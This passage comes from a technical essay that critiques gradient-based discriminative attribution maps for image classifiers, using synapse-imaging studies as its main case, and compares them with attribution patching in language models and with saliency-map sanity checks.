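| Either pixel is enough | $P_i$ rises from 0.00 to 0.12, still class $j$ | $P_j$ rises from 0.12 to 0.88, now class $j$ |
| Both pixels are necessary | $P_i$ rises from 0.12 to 0.88, now class $i$ | $P_j$ rises from 0.00 to 0.12, still class $i$ |

For the first classifier, the 2021 procedure needs both pixels to restore the class, while QuAC needs only one to change it. For the second, the 2021 procedure needs only one and QuAC needs both. So a small mask in one procedure doesn't imply a small mask in the other, and the scores aren't interchangeable.

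The direction of copying is also a reason to take the gradient at the counterfactual, as D-INGRADS does. The 2021 procedure starts from $x_C$ and makes small changes towards $x_R$, and the gradient at $x_C$ estimates the effect of the first changes. By the same reasoning, the gradient at the real image would suit QuAC better.

### The data sets

Eckstein and colleagues tested the maps on MNIST, on the synapse images (Synapses), and on Disc-A and Disc-B, two sets of shapes they generated.

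In Disc-A, each image contains between one and six triangles, and the class depends on whether the number is odd or even. The triangles vary in position, size, brightness, rotation and texture. An ordinary heatmap has no obvious target here, because no particular triangle makes the number even. The target is clearer when comparing a pair of images. If the generator turned four triangles into five by adding one, the heatmap should highlight the new triangle.

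In Disc-B, the classifier has to identify which of three shapes is missing, and an ordinary heatmap has no obvious way to highlight a shape that isn't there.

The synthetic sets aren't neutral ground. Eckstein and colleagues say in their appendix that they designed them to highlight the advantage of discriminative maps.

### The scores

The main experiments used VGG classifiers, a plain stack of convolutions and pooling steps. Higher scores are better.

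| Map | MNIST | Synapses | Disc-A | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **D-INGRADS** | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Input times gradient | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Residual (no gradient) | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| D-IG | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| D-DeepLIFT | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
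| D-GradCAM | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| GradCAM | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

D-IG and D-DeepLIFT are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT applied to the pair of images. GradCAM weights the activity in a late layer by its gradient, which produces coarse, blob-like maps. D-GradCAM applies the same weighting to the difference in activity between the two images.

The paper's main result is that every discriminative version beats its single-image version on every data set. For input times gradient, the improvement is 0.05 on MNIST, 0.04 on Synapses, 0.16 on Disc-A and 0.31 on Disc-B.

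Eckstein and colleagues repeated two of the experiments with ResNets, which add shortcuts around groups of layers:

| Map | MNIST | Disc-B |
|---|---|---|
| **D-INGRADS** | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Input times gradient | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Residual (no gradient) | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| D-IG | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| D-DeepLIFT | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Random | 0.46 | 0.47 |

The discriminative versions did better again. But access to the second image doesn't guarantee a good map, since D-GradCAM scored 0.44 on MNIST, slightly below random. Nobody trained a ResNet on Synapses. Disc-A is missing because every ResNet stayed at chance level on it, and there is no point in explaining a classifier that hasn't learned the task.

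### D-INGRADS against the residual

The residual uses no gradient, so comparing D-INGRADS with it tests whether the gradient contributes anything. D-INGRADS beat the residual in only one of the six experiments, by 0.02 on Synapses. It tied twice on Disc-B and lost by 0.02 on Disc-A and on both MNIST classifiers.

Most of the counterfactual version's advantage over ordinary input times gradient seems to come from having the second image, not from the gradient at that image. On Disc-B with the VGG classifier, ordinary input times gradient scored 0.60, while subtracting one image from the other, without using the classifier, scored 0.91.

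According to the paper, the residual performs well because MNIST images are sparse and simple and the cycle-GAN often changes very little. If the generator only adds one triangle, the difference image consists of that triangle and a gradient has nothing to filter out. Smoothing the mask probably narrows the gap between the methods further, since two maps that mark different pixels of the same triangle can produce nearly the same mask.

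On Synapses, the generator makes more changes, and the amount of change is a poor measure of importance. The gradient should help here, and for some methods it does: D-DeepLIFT scored 0.79 and D-IG 0.75, against 0.63 for the residual. D-INGRADS scored 0.65, a much smaller improvement.

That suggests the single gradient is the problem, since D-IG multiplies the same difference by an average of many gradients and does much better. Interference from a third class may also contribute, since the synapse classifier has six classes. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

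The table of scores has no error bars, so it isn't clear whether a difference of 0.02 is meaningful. The gap of 0.14 between D-DeepLIFT and D-INGRADS on Synapses is much less likely to be due to chance, though it comes from a single trained classifier.

### What the score rewards

Copying a region that is the same in both images makes the mask larger without changing the hybrid. The DAC score therefore penalises a map for highlighting anything the generator didn't change, even if the classifier relies on it.

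Suppose the generator changed a tenth of an image, and restoring that tenth raises the gain steadily from 0 to 0.9. A map that ranks the changed region first scores

$$0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.855$$

Another map first highlights an unchanged 30% of the image and then the changed region. Its gain stays at 0 until the mask covers 0.3, so it scores

$$0.1 \times 0.45 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.585$$

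The second map may show with complete accuracy what the classifier uses in the real image, but it loses 0.27 because the score measures something else. Single-image methods can't avoid this because they don't use the counterfactual.

The metric is still reasonable, since someone who wants to know what separates two classes has good reason to prefer the discriminative map. But part of that map's advantage over single-image maps comes from how the metric is defined, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence of the quality of the gradients. The residual is a fairer baseline because it uses the same pair of images. Multiplying each single-image map by the residual would be another useful control, because it would remove the unchanged regions and allow a fair comparison of the rest.

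The score also measures only the effect on the classifier, not whether a person could recognise anything in the copied region. If an imperceptible adversarial pattern in one corner gave a counterfactual its class, copying that corner back would restore class $i$, and a map that highlighted it would score very well. Such patterns are less likely with the cycle-GAN than with direct optimisation of the pixels, because the cycle-GAN learns without access to the classifier. Even so, a high DAC score is only a reason to inspect the region.

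### Replacing features instead of deleting them

The usual way to test a heatmap is to delete the highlighted pixels, for example by painting them black, and see how far the class score drops. Eckstein and colleagues object that the score could drop because the deleted pixels mattered, or because a black square in the middle of a synapse makes the image unlike any the classifier has seen, regardless of what the square covers.

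Replacement reduces this problem. In the hybrid, a cleft from the real image replaces a slightly different cleft in the counterfactual, in the same position and orientation. Swapping regions between two unrelated photographs is harder because the pieces may not fit, as Eckstein and colleagues point out about the 2019 method by Goyal and colleagues. *Making Heads or Tails*, by Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues, addresses this by requiring that both regions show the same semantic part. A generated counterfactual usually meets that requirement automatically, provided the generator leaves objects where they were.

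Even so, the hybrids may not be natural images. The hybrid avoids this risk only at the two ends of the curve, where it is either the counterfactual or the real image. In between, a mask can cut through an object. If it covers half of the extra triangle in a Disc-A image, the hybrid contains a fragment, and the number of triangles is neither clearly odd nor clearly even. Blurring the mask's edge avoids a hard seam but makes part of the triangle semi-transparent, which never happens in the training images.

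We may learn more about fragments than about triangles from the classifier's response to such an image. A direct check would be to train a second network to distinguish hybrids from real images and measure its accuracy. Eckstein and colleagues report no such check, so their argument shows that replacement is better than deletion in principle, but not how much of the problem remains.

### Photographs and region swapping

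*Discriminative Attribution from Paired Images* (Eckstein, Bukhari and colleagues, 2022), a workshop version of the work, reports results on six data sets. The accompanying code, DAPI, lists seven experiments, so Disc-A and Disc-B presumably count as one data set. The added data sets are horses and zebras, apples and oranges, and summer and winter scenes.

Pairs such as horses and zebras are a useful complement to the synapses because people already know what distinguishes the two classes. If the mask covers the sky, something has gone wrong. These pairs are also easy cases for the generator, since Zhu and colleagues used the same kinds of pairs to demonstrate the cycle-GAN.

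The workshop version also compares the method with the region swapping of Goyal and colleagues and reports an improvement over "similar approaches for counterfactual explainability". This comparison is more informative than the one with single-image heatmaps because both methods use two images. But it doesn't isolate the attribution method either, since one method uses a matched pair and the other uses unrelated images. DAPI makes it possible to separate the effect of the attribution method from the effect of the image pairing. Its comparison script accepts any of six maps, including input times gradient and the residual, and the original results can be downloaded.

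### Structural differences between synapses

The most convincing evidence for the general approach comes from measurements on real synapses. In a 2024 *Cell* study, Eckstein and colleagues trained a network that identified the neurotransmitter of 87% of individual synapses in a fly brain. They wanted to know what it had learned, both to rule out reliance on irrelevant cues and to find differences biologists hadn't noticed. They first tried single-image attribution, but the highlighted areas were too large and varied too much to interpret.

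They then made counterfactuals with a cycle-GAN, extracted small masks and inspected the pairs by eye. They counted a difference as a finding only if it appeared in both directions. For example, translating GABA synapses into acetylcholine synapses made the cleft brighter, and the reverse translation made it darker. They found at least one such difference for each of the 15 pairs of neurotransmitters.

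Some of the differences were extremely subtle. The vesicles of GABA and glutamate synapses differ in diameter by less than a pixel, which would be nearly impossible to see by comparing two unrelated synapses. In a matched pair, the same vesicle appears in the same place at two slightly different sizes.

A generator could have invented these differences, so the researchers checked them on original images. Annotators who didn't know the predicted neurotransmitter outlined the clefts, vesicles and T-bars (T-shaped structures on the sending side of the synapse) in 222 images: 85 of acetylcholine synapses, 75 of GABA and 62 of glutamate. The measurements confirmed the following:

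| Structure | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Cleft | brighter in acetylcholine than in GABA or glutamate | ≤ 0.0001 |
| Vesicles | larger in glutamate than in GABA | ≤ 0.001 |
| T-bar | darker in glutamate than in acetylcholine | ≤ 0.001 |

This is much stronger evidence than a DAC score, because it doesn't rely on the generator or hybrid images. The masks led to specific predictions about real synapses that held up.

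The vesicle result is somewhat less secure than its p-value suggests. The annotators measured 4,264 vesicles in 222 images, about 19 per image, and the test treats vesicles from the same synapse as independent once the neurotransmitter is known. If vesicles within a synapse resemble each other for other reasons, such as section thickness, the effective sample is smaller. The measurements cover only three of the six neurotransmitters, so only three of the 15 pairs.

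The measurements show that the classes differ, but the evidence that the network uses the difference still comes from the masks and hybrids. The network could also be using other, irrelevant cues, such as where in the brain a synapse is. A separate test suggests that it probably doesn't just rely on location, because accuracy stayed high when the researchers trained it on some brain regions and tested it on others.

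It is harder to say how much the attribution step contributed. The researchers looked at complete image pairs as well as masks, and might have noticed the brighter cleft from the pairs alone. They report no comparison with annotators who saw only the pairs, or who saw masks made from the residual.

Any contribution from attribution here came from the modified DeepLIFT, not D-INGRADS. That choice fits the 2021 scores, where D-DeepLIFT did best on synapses.

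### QuAC and the Kenyon cells

QuAC has moved away from D-INGRADS too. Funke Lab's attribution tutorial computes discriminative integrated gradients, with ordinary integrated gradients for comparison. The sample output in Funke Lab's *Scoring attributions using QuAC* contains folders only for discriminative DeepLIFT and discriminative integrated gradients. According to Funke Lab's *Interacting with QuAC results*, the software then keeps the best-scoring method for each image and sorts the explanations by score.

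This is a sensible way to find clear examples, but it makes the top of the list unrepresentative. If an unusual 5% of synapses are easy to classify, their explanations will come first, and someone who looks only at the top ten may mistake the features of those synapses for features of the whole class.

Funke Lab tested QuAC on the fly synapses and on synthetic images of protein clumping in cells, where the true differences between the classes were known. For acetylcholine and dopamine synapses, the highest-scoring explanations showed changes in the length of the cleft, the size of some vesicles, and the postsynaptic densities, which are dark patches on the receiving side.

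The group also used QuAC to investigate a systematic error. Kenyon cells are neurons involved in the fly's sense of smell. Laboratory experiments show that they release acetylcholine, but the classifier predicts dopamine. Funke Lab translated images of Kenyon cell synapses from the predicted class, dopamine, to the true one, acetylcholine, and annotated the changes in 100 high-scoring explanations. The group had already found three of the common changes between acetylcholine and dopamine synapses that the classifier labels correctly. Funke Lab concludes that Kenyon cell synapses look more like the dopamine synapses in the training data than like the acetylcholine ones.

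That may well be true, but the explanations alone are weak evidence for it. A generator that has learned to turn dopamine synapses into acetylcholine synapses will tend to make its usual changes to any image, and the classifier will respond to the features it normally uses to separate the two types. So some of the same features would probably turn up even if Kenyon cell synapses were unusual in another way. Measuring the original images would avoid this problem, as it did for the brighter cleft.

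Funke Lab proposes such a test. In flies, one synapse can have several receiving partners, and synapses with longer clefts tend to have more. The wiring diagram of the fly brain lists all the connections, so biologists can count the partners at Kenyon cell synapses and compare the counts with those at ordinary acetylcholine and dopamine synapses, without using a generator or a classifier.

Outside checks of the method are scarce. Adjavon, the first author of QuAC, lists it as a preprint from December 2024, and there seems to be no journal version or independent replication of the DAC scores yet. The closest thing to a replication is the medical imaging study by Geiger and colleagues, in which gradient maps concentrated more on the diseased region than the raw differences did. That study used different generators, a different measure and averaged gradients, so it supports filtering the differences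 with gradients but doesn't show whether a single gradient is enough.

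## When one gradient misjudges a large change

D-INGRADS takes the classifier's gradient at the counterfactual image and multiplies it by the whole difference between the original and counterfactual images. If the gradient changes between the two images, the estimate can be badly wrong.

A function of two inputs is enough to show this:

$$y = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

The inputs could be two marks in an image, each 1 if present and 0 if absent, where either mark alone identifies a class. The first mark raises $y$ to 1 and the second adds nothing. With both marks present, fading either one slightly does not change $y$, so both slopes are zero even though only these marks affect $y$, a problem called *saturation*.

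If the real image has both marks and the generator removes them, $y$ falls by 1. Each slope at the counterfactual $(0, 0)$ is 1 and each input has changed by −1, so the estimate is a fall of 2. If the real image is blank and the generator adds both marks, $y$ rises by 1. Both slopes at the counterfactual $(1, 1)$ are zero, so the estimate is no change.

| Real image | Counterfactual | True change | Estimate, gradient at counterfactual | Estimate, gradient at real image |
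|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Taking the gradient at the real image leads to the same two errors with the cases swapped, because moving the expansion point changes where saturation causes problems without removing it.

Which changes the gradient misses depends on where the function is flat. The earlier neuron, $\text{ReLU}(p - 0.5)$, was flat while the feature was absent, so the gradient at the counterfactual captured added features and missed deleted ones. Here the output is flat while both marks are present, so the pattern reverses. A deep network can have both kinds of flatness, so it's hard to say in advance which image is the safer expansion point.

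### Kinks and rapid fluctuations

One can build the same function from a single ReLU neuron as $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$. The slopes jump from 1 to 0 where the neuron switches off.

A large ReLU network has many such kinks. As long as the same neurons stay active, its logits are exactly linear in the pixels and the gradient is constant. Each time a neuron switches on or off, the gradient jumps to a new value. Along the straight line from $x_R$ to $x_C$, each linear region contributes its slope times the distance the line covers in it, and these contributions add up to the total change in the logit. The gradient at $x_C$ is correct only for the last region, and it doesn't show whether that region covers 90% of the line or 1%.

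Slopes can also fluctuate so fast that they say little about the overall trend. Take

$$f(x) = x + 0.02 \sin(100x)$$

This function stays within 0.02 of the line $f(x) = x$, and it rises by 0.99 between 0 and 1. But its slope is $1 + 2\cos(100x)$, which varies between −1 and 3. The slope is 2.72 at $x = 1$ and −0.64 at $x = 0.98$. Multiplying a difference of 1 by either slope would give the wrong size for the change, and the negative slope would also give the wrong direction.

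Funke Lab describes the gradients of many standard classifiers as quite noisy, varying even when the input changes too little for the human eye to see. Two nearly identical counterfactuals could therefore produce noticeably different D-INGRADS maps.

### Confident counterfactuals

The softmax also has a flat region, because the factor $f_j(1 - f_j)$ in the two-class gradient shrinks as the classifier becomes certain. Eckstein and colleagues require a class-$j$ probability of at least 0.8, so their expansion points lie where the probability has already begun to level off.

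To isolate the effect, suppose the difference between the logits is linear in the pixels, and the classifier's confidence in class $i$ on the real image equals its confidence in class $j$ on the counterfactual.

| Probability of $j$ at counterfactual | Factor $f_j(1 - f_j)$ | True rise in $f_j$ | D-INGRADS total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.6 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.98 | 0.091 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.998 | 0.014 |

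The more thoroughly the generator changes the class, the fainter the map becomes.

With two classes, pixels can still be ranked within one image, but attributions can't be compared reliably between images. In an average of maps over many pairs, a counterfactual with probability 0.8 counts sixteen times as much as one with probability 0.99 that has the same pixel changes and logit gradients. The average therefore mostly describes the least convincing counterfactuals. Rescaling each map to the same total before averaging avoids this.

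Funke Lab mentions classifiers so confident that their gradients disappear entirely. In 32-bit arithmetic, any probability above about 0.99999997 rounds to exactly 1, which makes the factor exactly 0. A lead of about 17 in the logits is enough to cause this.

Differentiating the logit difference removes this factor, but saturation can still occur inside the network. For example, the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ contains no softmax, but it is flat when $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 1.

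### Averaging the gradient along the path

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope with an average of slopes. The discriminative form, D-IG, works like this:

1. Blend the two images in small steps, from entirely real to entirely counterfactual.
2. Compute the gradient of the class-$j$ output at each blend.
3. Average these gradients pixel by pixel.
4. Multiply the average by the difference between the images.

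With very many steps, the average becomes an integral:

$$\text{D-IG}_k(x_R, x_C) = (x_C - x_R)_k \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}\big(x_R + \alpha(x_C - x_R)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Four evenly spaced blends between $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have input sums of 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The slopes of $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at these points are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Each mark therefore gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to 1, the function's true change.

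The total comes out right for other functions too. By the chain rule, the output changes with $\alpha$ at the rate

$$\sum_k \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_k}\,(x_C - x_R)_k$$

Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the whole change, $f_j(x_C) - f_j(x_R)$, and pixel $k$'s part of it is its D-IG score. The scores therefore sum to the whole change, a property called *completeness*. D-IG also handles the confident counterfactual, because the path passes through the steep middle of the softmax. In the three-pixel example, D-IG gives $p_1$ the full rise of 0.684, while D-INGRADS gives it 0.181.

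Averaging only the two endpoint gradients takes much less computation and happens to give 0.5 per mark here as well. But if the function rises more steeply, as $\min(1, 3x_1 + 3x_2)$ does, the endpoint slopes are 3 and 0, and their average is 1.5. The path average is still 0.5 because the slope is 3 along only a sixth of the path.

D-IG needs one forward and one backward pass through the classifier for every step, and too few steps lead to errors. If the logit difference runs evenly from −20 to 20, nearly all of the rise in probability happens in a short stretch in the middle. Ten evenly spaced steps then give a total of 0.86 instead of 1, while fifty give almost exactly 1. By completeness, the scores should add up to the actual change in output, so comparing the two is a simple test for this error. Even fifty passes per pair take little computing time compared with the five GPU-days needed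 to train each cycle-GAN, so computing time is a weak reason to prefer a single gradient.

### Swapping the two images

Swapping $x_R$ and $x_C$ in D-IG doesn't change the set of blends, so the average gradient stays the same. The difference between the images changes sign, so every score does too. A map of absolute scores is therefore the same in either order.

In D-INGRADS, the swap also changes the image at which the gradient is computed. For a blank image and one with two marks, the total absolute score is 2 with the gradient at the blank image and 0 with the gradient at the marked one.

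This is why it matters little that Funke Lab and Eckstein and colleagues define D-IG with opposite baselines. Swapping the baseline reverses the difference between the images, which changes only the sign of the scores. Funke Lab starts from the generated image and differentiates the output for the real image's class. With two classes, the change of class reverses the sign again, so the scores match those of Eckstein and colleagues. With more classes, the maps can differ, but only because the two versions differentiate different outputs.

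### What can go wrong between two images

Most of the blends depict nothing real. If the generator has moved a synaptic cleft by a few pixels, the halfway blend shows two faint clefts side by side. The classifier was never trained on such an image, yet its gradient there counts as much as the gradient at any other blend.

Geiger and colleagues argue that this problem is smaller with a counterfactual baseline, since a blend of two similar images is more likely to look plausible than a blend with a black square. They also derive a limit on the error. Let $x$ be the image, $x^*$ an ideal counterfactual that differs from it only where the disease is, and $b$ the baseline that someone actually uses. Then

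$$\|\text{IG}(x; b) - \text{IG}(x; x^*)\| \le \left(\frac{L}{2}\,\|x - x^*\| + G\right)\|b - x^*\|$$

where $G$ limits how large the gradient can be and $L$ how fast it can change from place to place. The limit shrinks as the baseline approaches the ideal counterfactual. But it's a worst case, so a closer baseline may still do worse on a particular image. In a ReLU network the gradient jumps at every kink, and no finite $L$ exists.

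A path of realistic images would be preferable. Charachon, Cournède and colleagues, in *Visual Explanation by Unifying Adversarial Generation and Feature Importance Attributions*, considered one that blends the compressed codes of the two images and redraws each blend with the generator. They gave it up because the matrix that relates codes to pixels can have around a billion entries, and the method would need it at several points. (It needs only the product of that matrix with a single vector, which automatic differentiation can compute without building the matrix, so the obstacle may be smaller than it looks.)

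They settled for the straight line with 50 steps and tested it on brain scans with tumours and chest X-rays with pneumonia. Their formula multiplies the averaged gradient by the square of the pixel difference, so it isn't quite D-IG and its scores don't add up to the change in output. The table gives the overlap between the area marked as diseased and the highest-scoring tenth of pixels in the X-ray maps, where 1 is a perfect match. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.170.

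| Map | Altered image against original | Altered image against redrawn original |
|---|---|---|
| Difference only | 0.221 | 0.299 |
| With averaged gradient | 0.269 | 0.289 |
| With averaged absolute gradient | 0.300 | 0.323 |
| The same, blurred | 0.321 | 0.335 |

The signed average helped with one way of comparing the images and hurt slightly with the other. The absolute average did better in both, perhaps because slopes of opposite sign no longer cancel. But without that cancellation, fluctuations add up. In the example of $x + 0.02\sin(100x)$, the average slope is about 1, as it should be, but the average absolute slope is 1.44. Charachon and colleagues found that their maps tended to be noisy despite the averaging, so they added the blur.

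Zhuo and Ge trace part of this noise to stretches of the path where the output barely changes. Individual pixels can still have nonzero slopes there. For example, two pixels that both brighten by 1 over the whole path could have slopes of 0.3 and −0.3 on such a stretch. If the stretch makes up half the path, it adds 0.15 to one pixel's score and −0.15 to the other's, even though their combined effect there is zero. The scores still add up to the correct total, so checking completeness won't reveal the problem.

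Their remedy is a curved path that follows the steps of the search that produced their counterfactual. The prediction then changes quickly, and less of the path lies in regions where the prediction barely changes. However, this method did worse than a black baseline in the medical tests.

The division of credit also depends on the path. If the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ adds one mark and then the other, the first mark gets the full score of 1 and the second gets 0. This path and the straight line both satisfy completeness, so completeness doesn't determine which division is right, though the straight line at least treats the two marks alike.

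### DeepLIFT and SmoothGrad

DeepLIFT compares the network's activity on two images instead of following a path between them. Its simplest version, the Rescale rule, replaces each neuron's slope with the difference in the neuron's output between the two images divided by the difference in its input.

In $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, the neuron's input goes from 1 on the blank image to −1 on the image with both marks, and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is $-1/-2 = 0.5$. Using this ratio in place of the slope gives each mark a score of 0.5, the same as D-IG. The discriminative form, D-DeepLIFT, uses the real and counterfactual images as the two inputs and multiplies the result by their difference.

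This takes a forward pass for each image and one modified backward pass, which is far less computation than D-IG, but the software needs a suitable rule for every type of layer. Sarpong and Commey note that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the steps between inputs are small, but the two can differ when the steps are large.

DeepLIFT can also give different scores to networks that compute the same function. For nonnegative pixel values, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ equals $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 0.5) - x_2)$. Going from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.25)$ raises both outputs from 0 to 0.25. DeepLIFT gives the two pixels 0.33 and −0.08 in the first network, and 0.5 and −0.25 in the second. Integrated gradients gives 0.33 and −0.08 in both, since it uses only the function's slopes.

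SmoothGrad addresses fluctuating gradients by averaging the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added. In the fluctuating example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.03 lowers the slope at $x = 1$ from 2.72 to 1.02. Eckstein and colleagues don't define a discriminative SmoothGrad, but the obvious form averages the gradient over noisy copies of $x_C$ and multiplies it by $x_C - x_R$.

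It does little about saturation, though. At $(1, 1)$, the slope stays zero until the sum of the inputs falls from 2 to below 1. With a noise level of 0.1 per input, a drop that large is seven standard deviations. Even with noise of 0.5, which would ruin an image with values from 0 to 1, the sum falls below 1 in only 8% of the copies, and the average slope is 0.08 instead of 0.5.

| Method | Cost per image pair | Score per mark, (0, 0) to (1, 1) |
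|---|---|---|
| D-INGRADS | One gradient | 0 |
| SmoothGrad at the counterfactual | One gradient per noisy copy | About 0 |
| D-IG | One gradient per step | 0.5 |
| D-DeepLIFT | Two forward passes, one modified backward pass | 0.5 |

The two methods that give the right answer here are also the ones that clearly beat D-INGRADS on the synapse images.

### A direct test inside language models

Researchers who study language models use the same estimate under the name of *attribution patching*, and they have measured its error directly.

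*Activation patching* tests which internal components of a model produce a behaviour. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts. In the first, the city is Barcelona and the model should complete the country as Spain. In the second, the city is Beijing and the country is China. To test a component, one runs the model on the Barcelona prompt but replaces that component's activation with its value from the Beijing prompt, then records how the output changes. Each component requires a separate run, and Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

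Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from one backward pass. If $a$ is the activation on the first prompt, $a + \delta$ the activation on the second, and $M$ the output of interest, the true effect and its estimate are

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Like D-INGRADS, the estimate multiplies a gradient at one input by the difference between two inputs. D-GradCAM is even more similar to the estimate because it also uses activations. The test is easier than D-INGRADS's task in one respect, because activation patching changes one component at a time, while a counterfactual changes many pixels at once and their joint effects add to the error.

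In an early test, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared estimated and true effects for connections between components and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For one outlier, they moved the activation gradually from one value to the other and found that the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off. The function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ behaves the same way as the number of marks goes from zero to two.

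Kramár and colleagues identified two reasons the estimate misses important components. One is saturated attention. A language model weights earlier words using a softmax, and if one word already has nearly all the weight, the gradient is close to zero even when the other prompt would shift the weight elsewhere. They fixed this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

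The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 5 directly and lowers it by 4 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by a quarter, the estimate is 0. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeated the backward pass with one layer's gradient blocked at a time, and averaged the absolute results. Of the three neurons whose ranking this improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as one would expect from cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so its error must have had another cause.

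Despite these failures, attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than any other shortcut they tried. They used it to shortlist components, then checked those with real interventions. A false alarm adds only one extra run, but a missed component may never be checked.

The size of the error depends heavily on the component. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between estimated and true effects in eight models, on sentences where the model has to work out who receives an object. For the outputs of the MLP layers (the blocks of neurons between attention layers) in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for gradient estimates, so they were useless. Their method raised the correlation to 0.956 for the same outputs and improved it less for attention.

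The method replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. It treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants, and replaces each neuron's slope with its output divided by its input. In a plain ReLU image classifier, relevance propagation with its basic rule is equivalent to using the ordinary gradient, so the high correlation doesn't imply any improvement to D-INGRADS.

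Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, give the most detailed error figures. For the five components with the largest true effects, they report the average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. This error was between 7.41% and 68.65% across fourteen combinations of model and task. They then added a second-order term, half the curvature along the step, either once or in five shorter steps. The table compares these corrections with integrated gradients.

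| Model and task | One gradient | Plus curvature | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, recipient | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, recipient | 14.80% | 5.69% | 2.94% | 3.16% |
| Pythia-410M, recipient | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |

In the first two rows, sampling more points along the way removes most of the error, which is good evidence that relying on a single slope caused it. In the third row, adding a single curvature term more than doubles the error because the step is too long for that term to be accurate.

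The 64% error after ten steps in the last row is puzzling. For a single component, the average slope along the path times the total change equals the true effect exactly, so the error of integrated gradients should approach zero as the number of steps grows. The slope may fluctuate too fast for ten samples to capture, but on the Pythia task in the third row, the error was still about 18% after 35 steps. Perhaps the estimate and the intervention differ in some other way in these tests, in which case the highest figures overstate the error due to the gradient.

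Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the component's own, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Most of the error arises in later layers, so correcting for the component's own nonlinearity isn't enough. A curvature term would help even less for an image classifier with ReLU neurons. The logits have no curvature within a linear region, so the term misses any kink further along the path, which averaging the gradient over the path can account for.

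These errors are also systematic. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an example from GPT-2 in which four components account for 80% of the error. Errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, and a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over more prompts leaves much of it in place. The same could be true of D-INGRADS maps averaged over many image pairs, if the generator keeps making the same kind of change.

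Recurring errors are predictable, so they can sometimes be corrected. Zhang and colleagues measured a small, representative sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. On Gemma-2-9B, this gave an average error 17% to 26% lower than using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Corrections learned from earlier prompts cut the error of average effects by 75% to 79% on one task, but raised it by 52% for one model on another task.

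For small regions of an image, such corrections are unnecessary because exact measurements take little compute. A synapse image of 128 by 128 pixels divides into 256 patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Copying each patch in turn from the real image into the counterfactual takes 256 runs of the classifier and gives the exact effect of each patch on its own, without using a gradient.

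## Whether gradient maps show what the classifier uses

If a photograph shows a bird against a plain sky, almost any map computed from the photograph will outline the bird, even if the network has never learned what a bird is. The outline is therefore weak evidence of what the classifier uses. Researchers have tried to get stronger evidence by damaging the network, deleting pixels, retraining, and attacking the maps. Nobody seems to have run most of these tests on D-INGRADS, so most of what this section says about it is inferred from its formula.

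### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, block by block, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. A map that stays the same throughout can't depend on what the network learned. They tested Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

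The bare gradient changed, as it should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed. With input times gradient, the outline of a bird stayed visible after many blocks were randomised, and the absolute values of the scores still correlated with the originals. But the correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

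In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Its input-times-gradient map of a handwritten 0 still showed the 0, and they thought it conceivable that an analyst who saw only the map would take it for a legitimate explanation.

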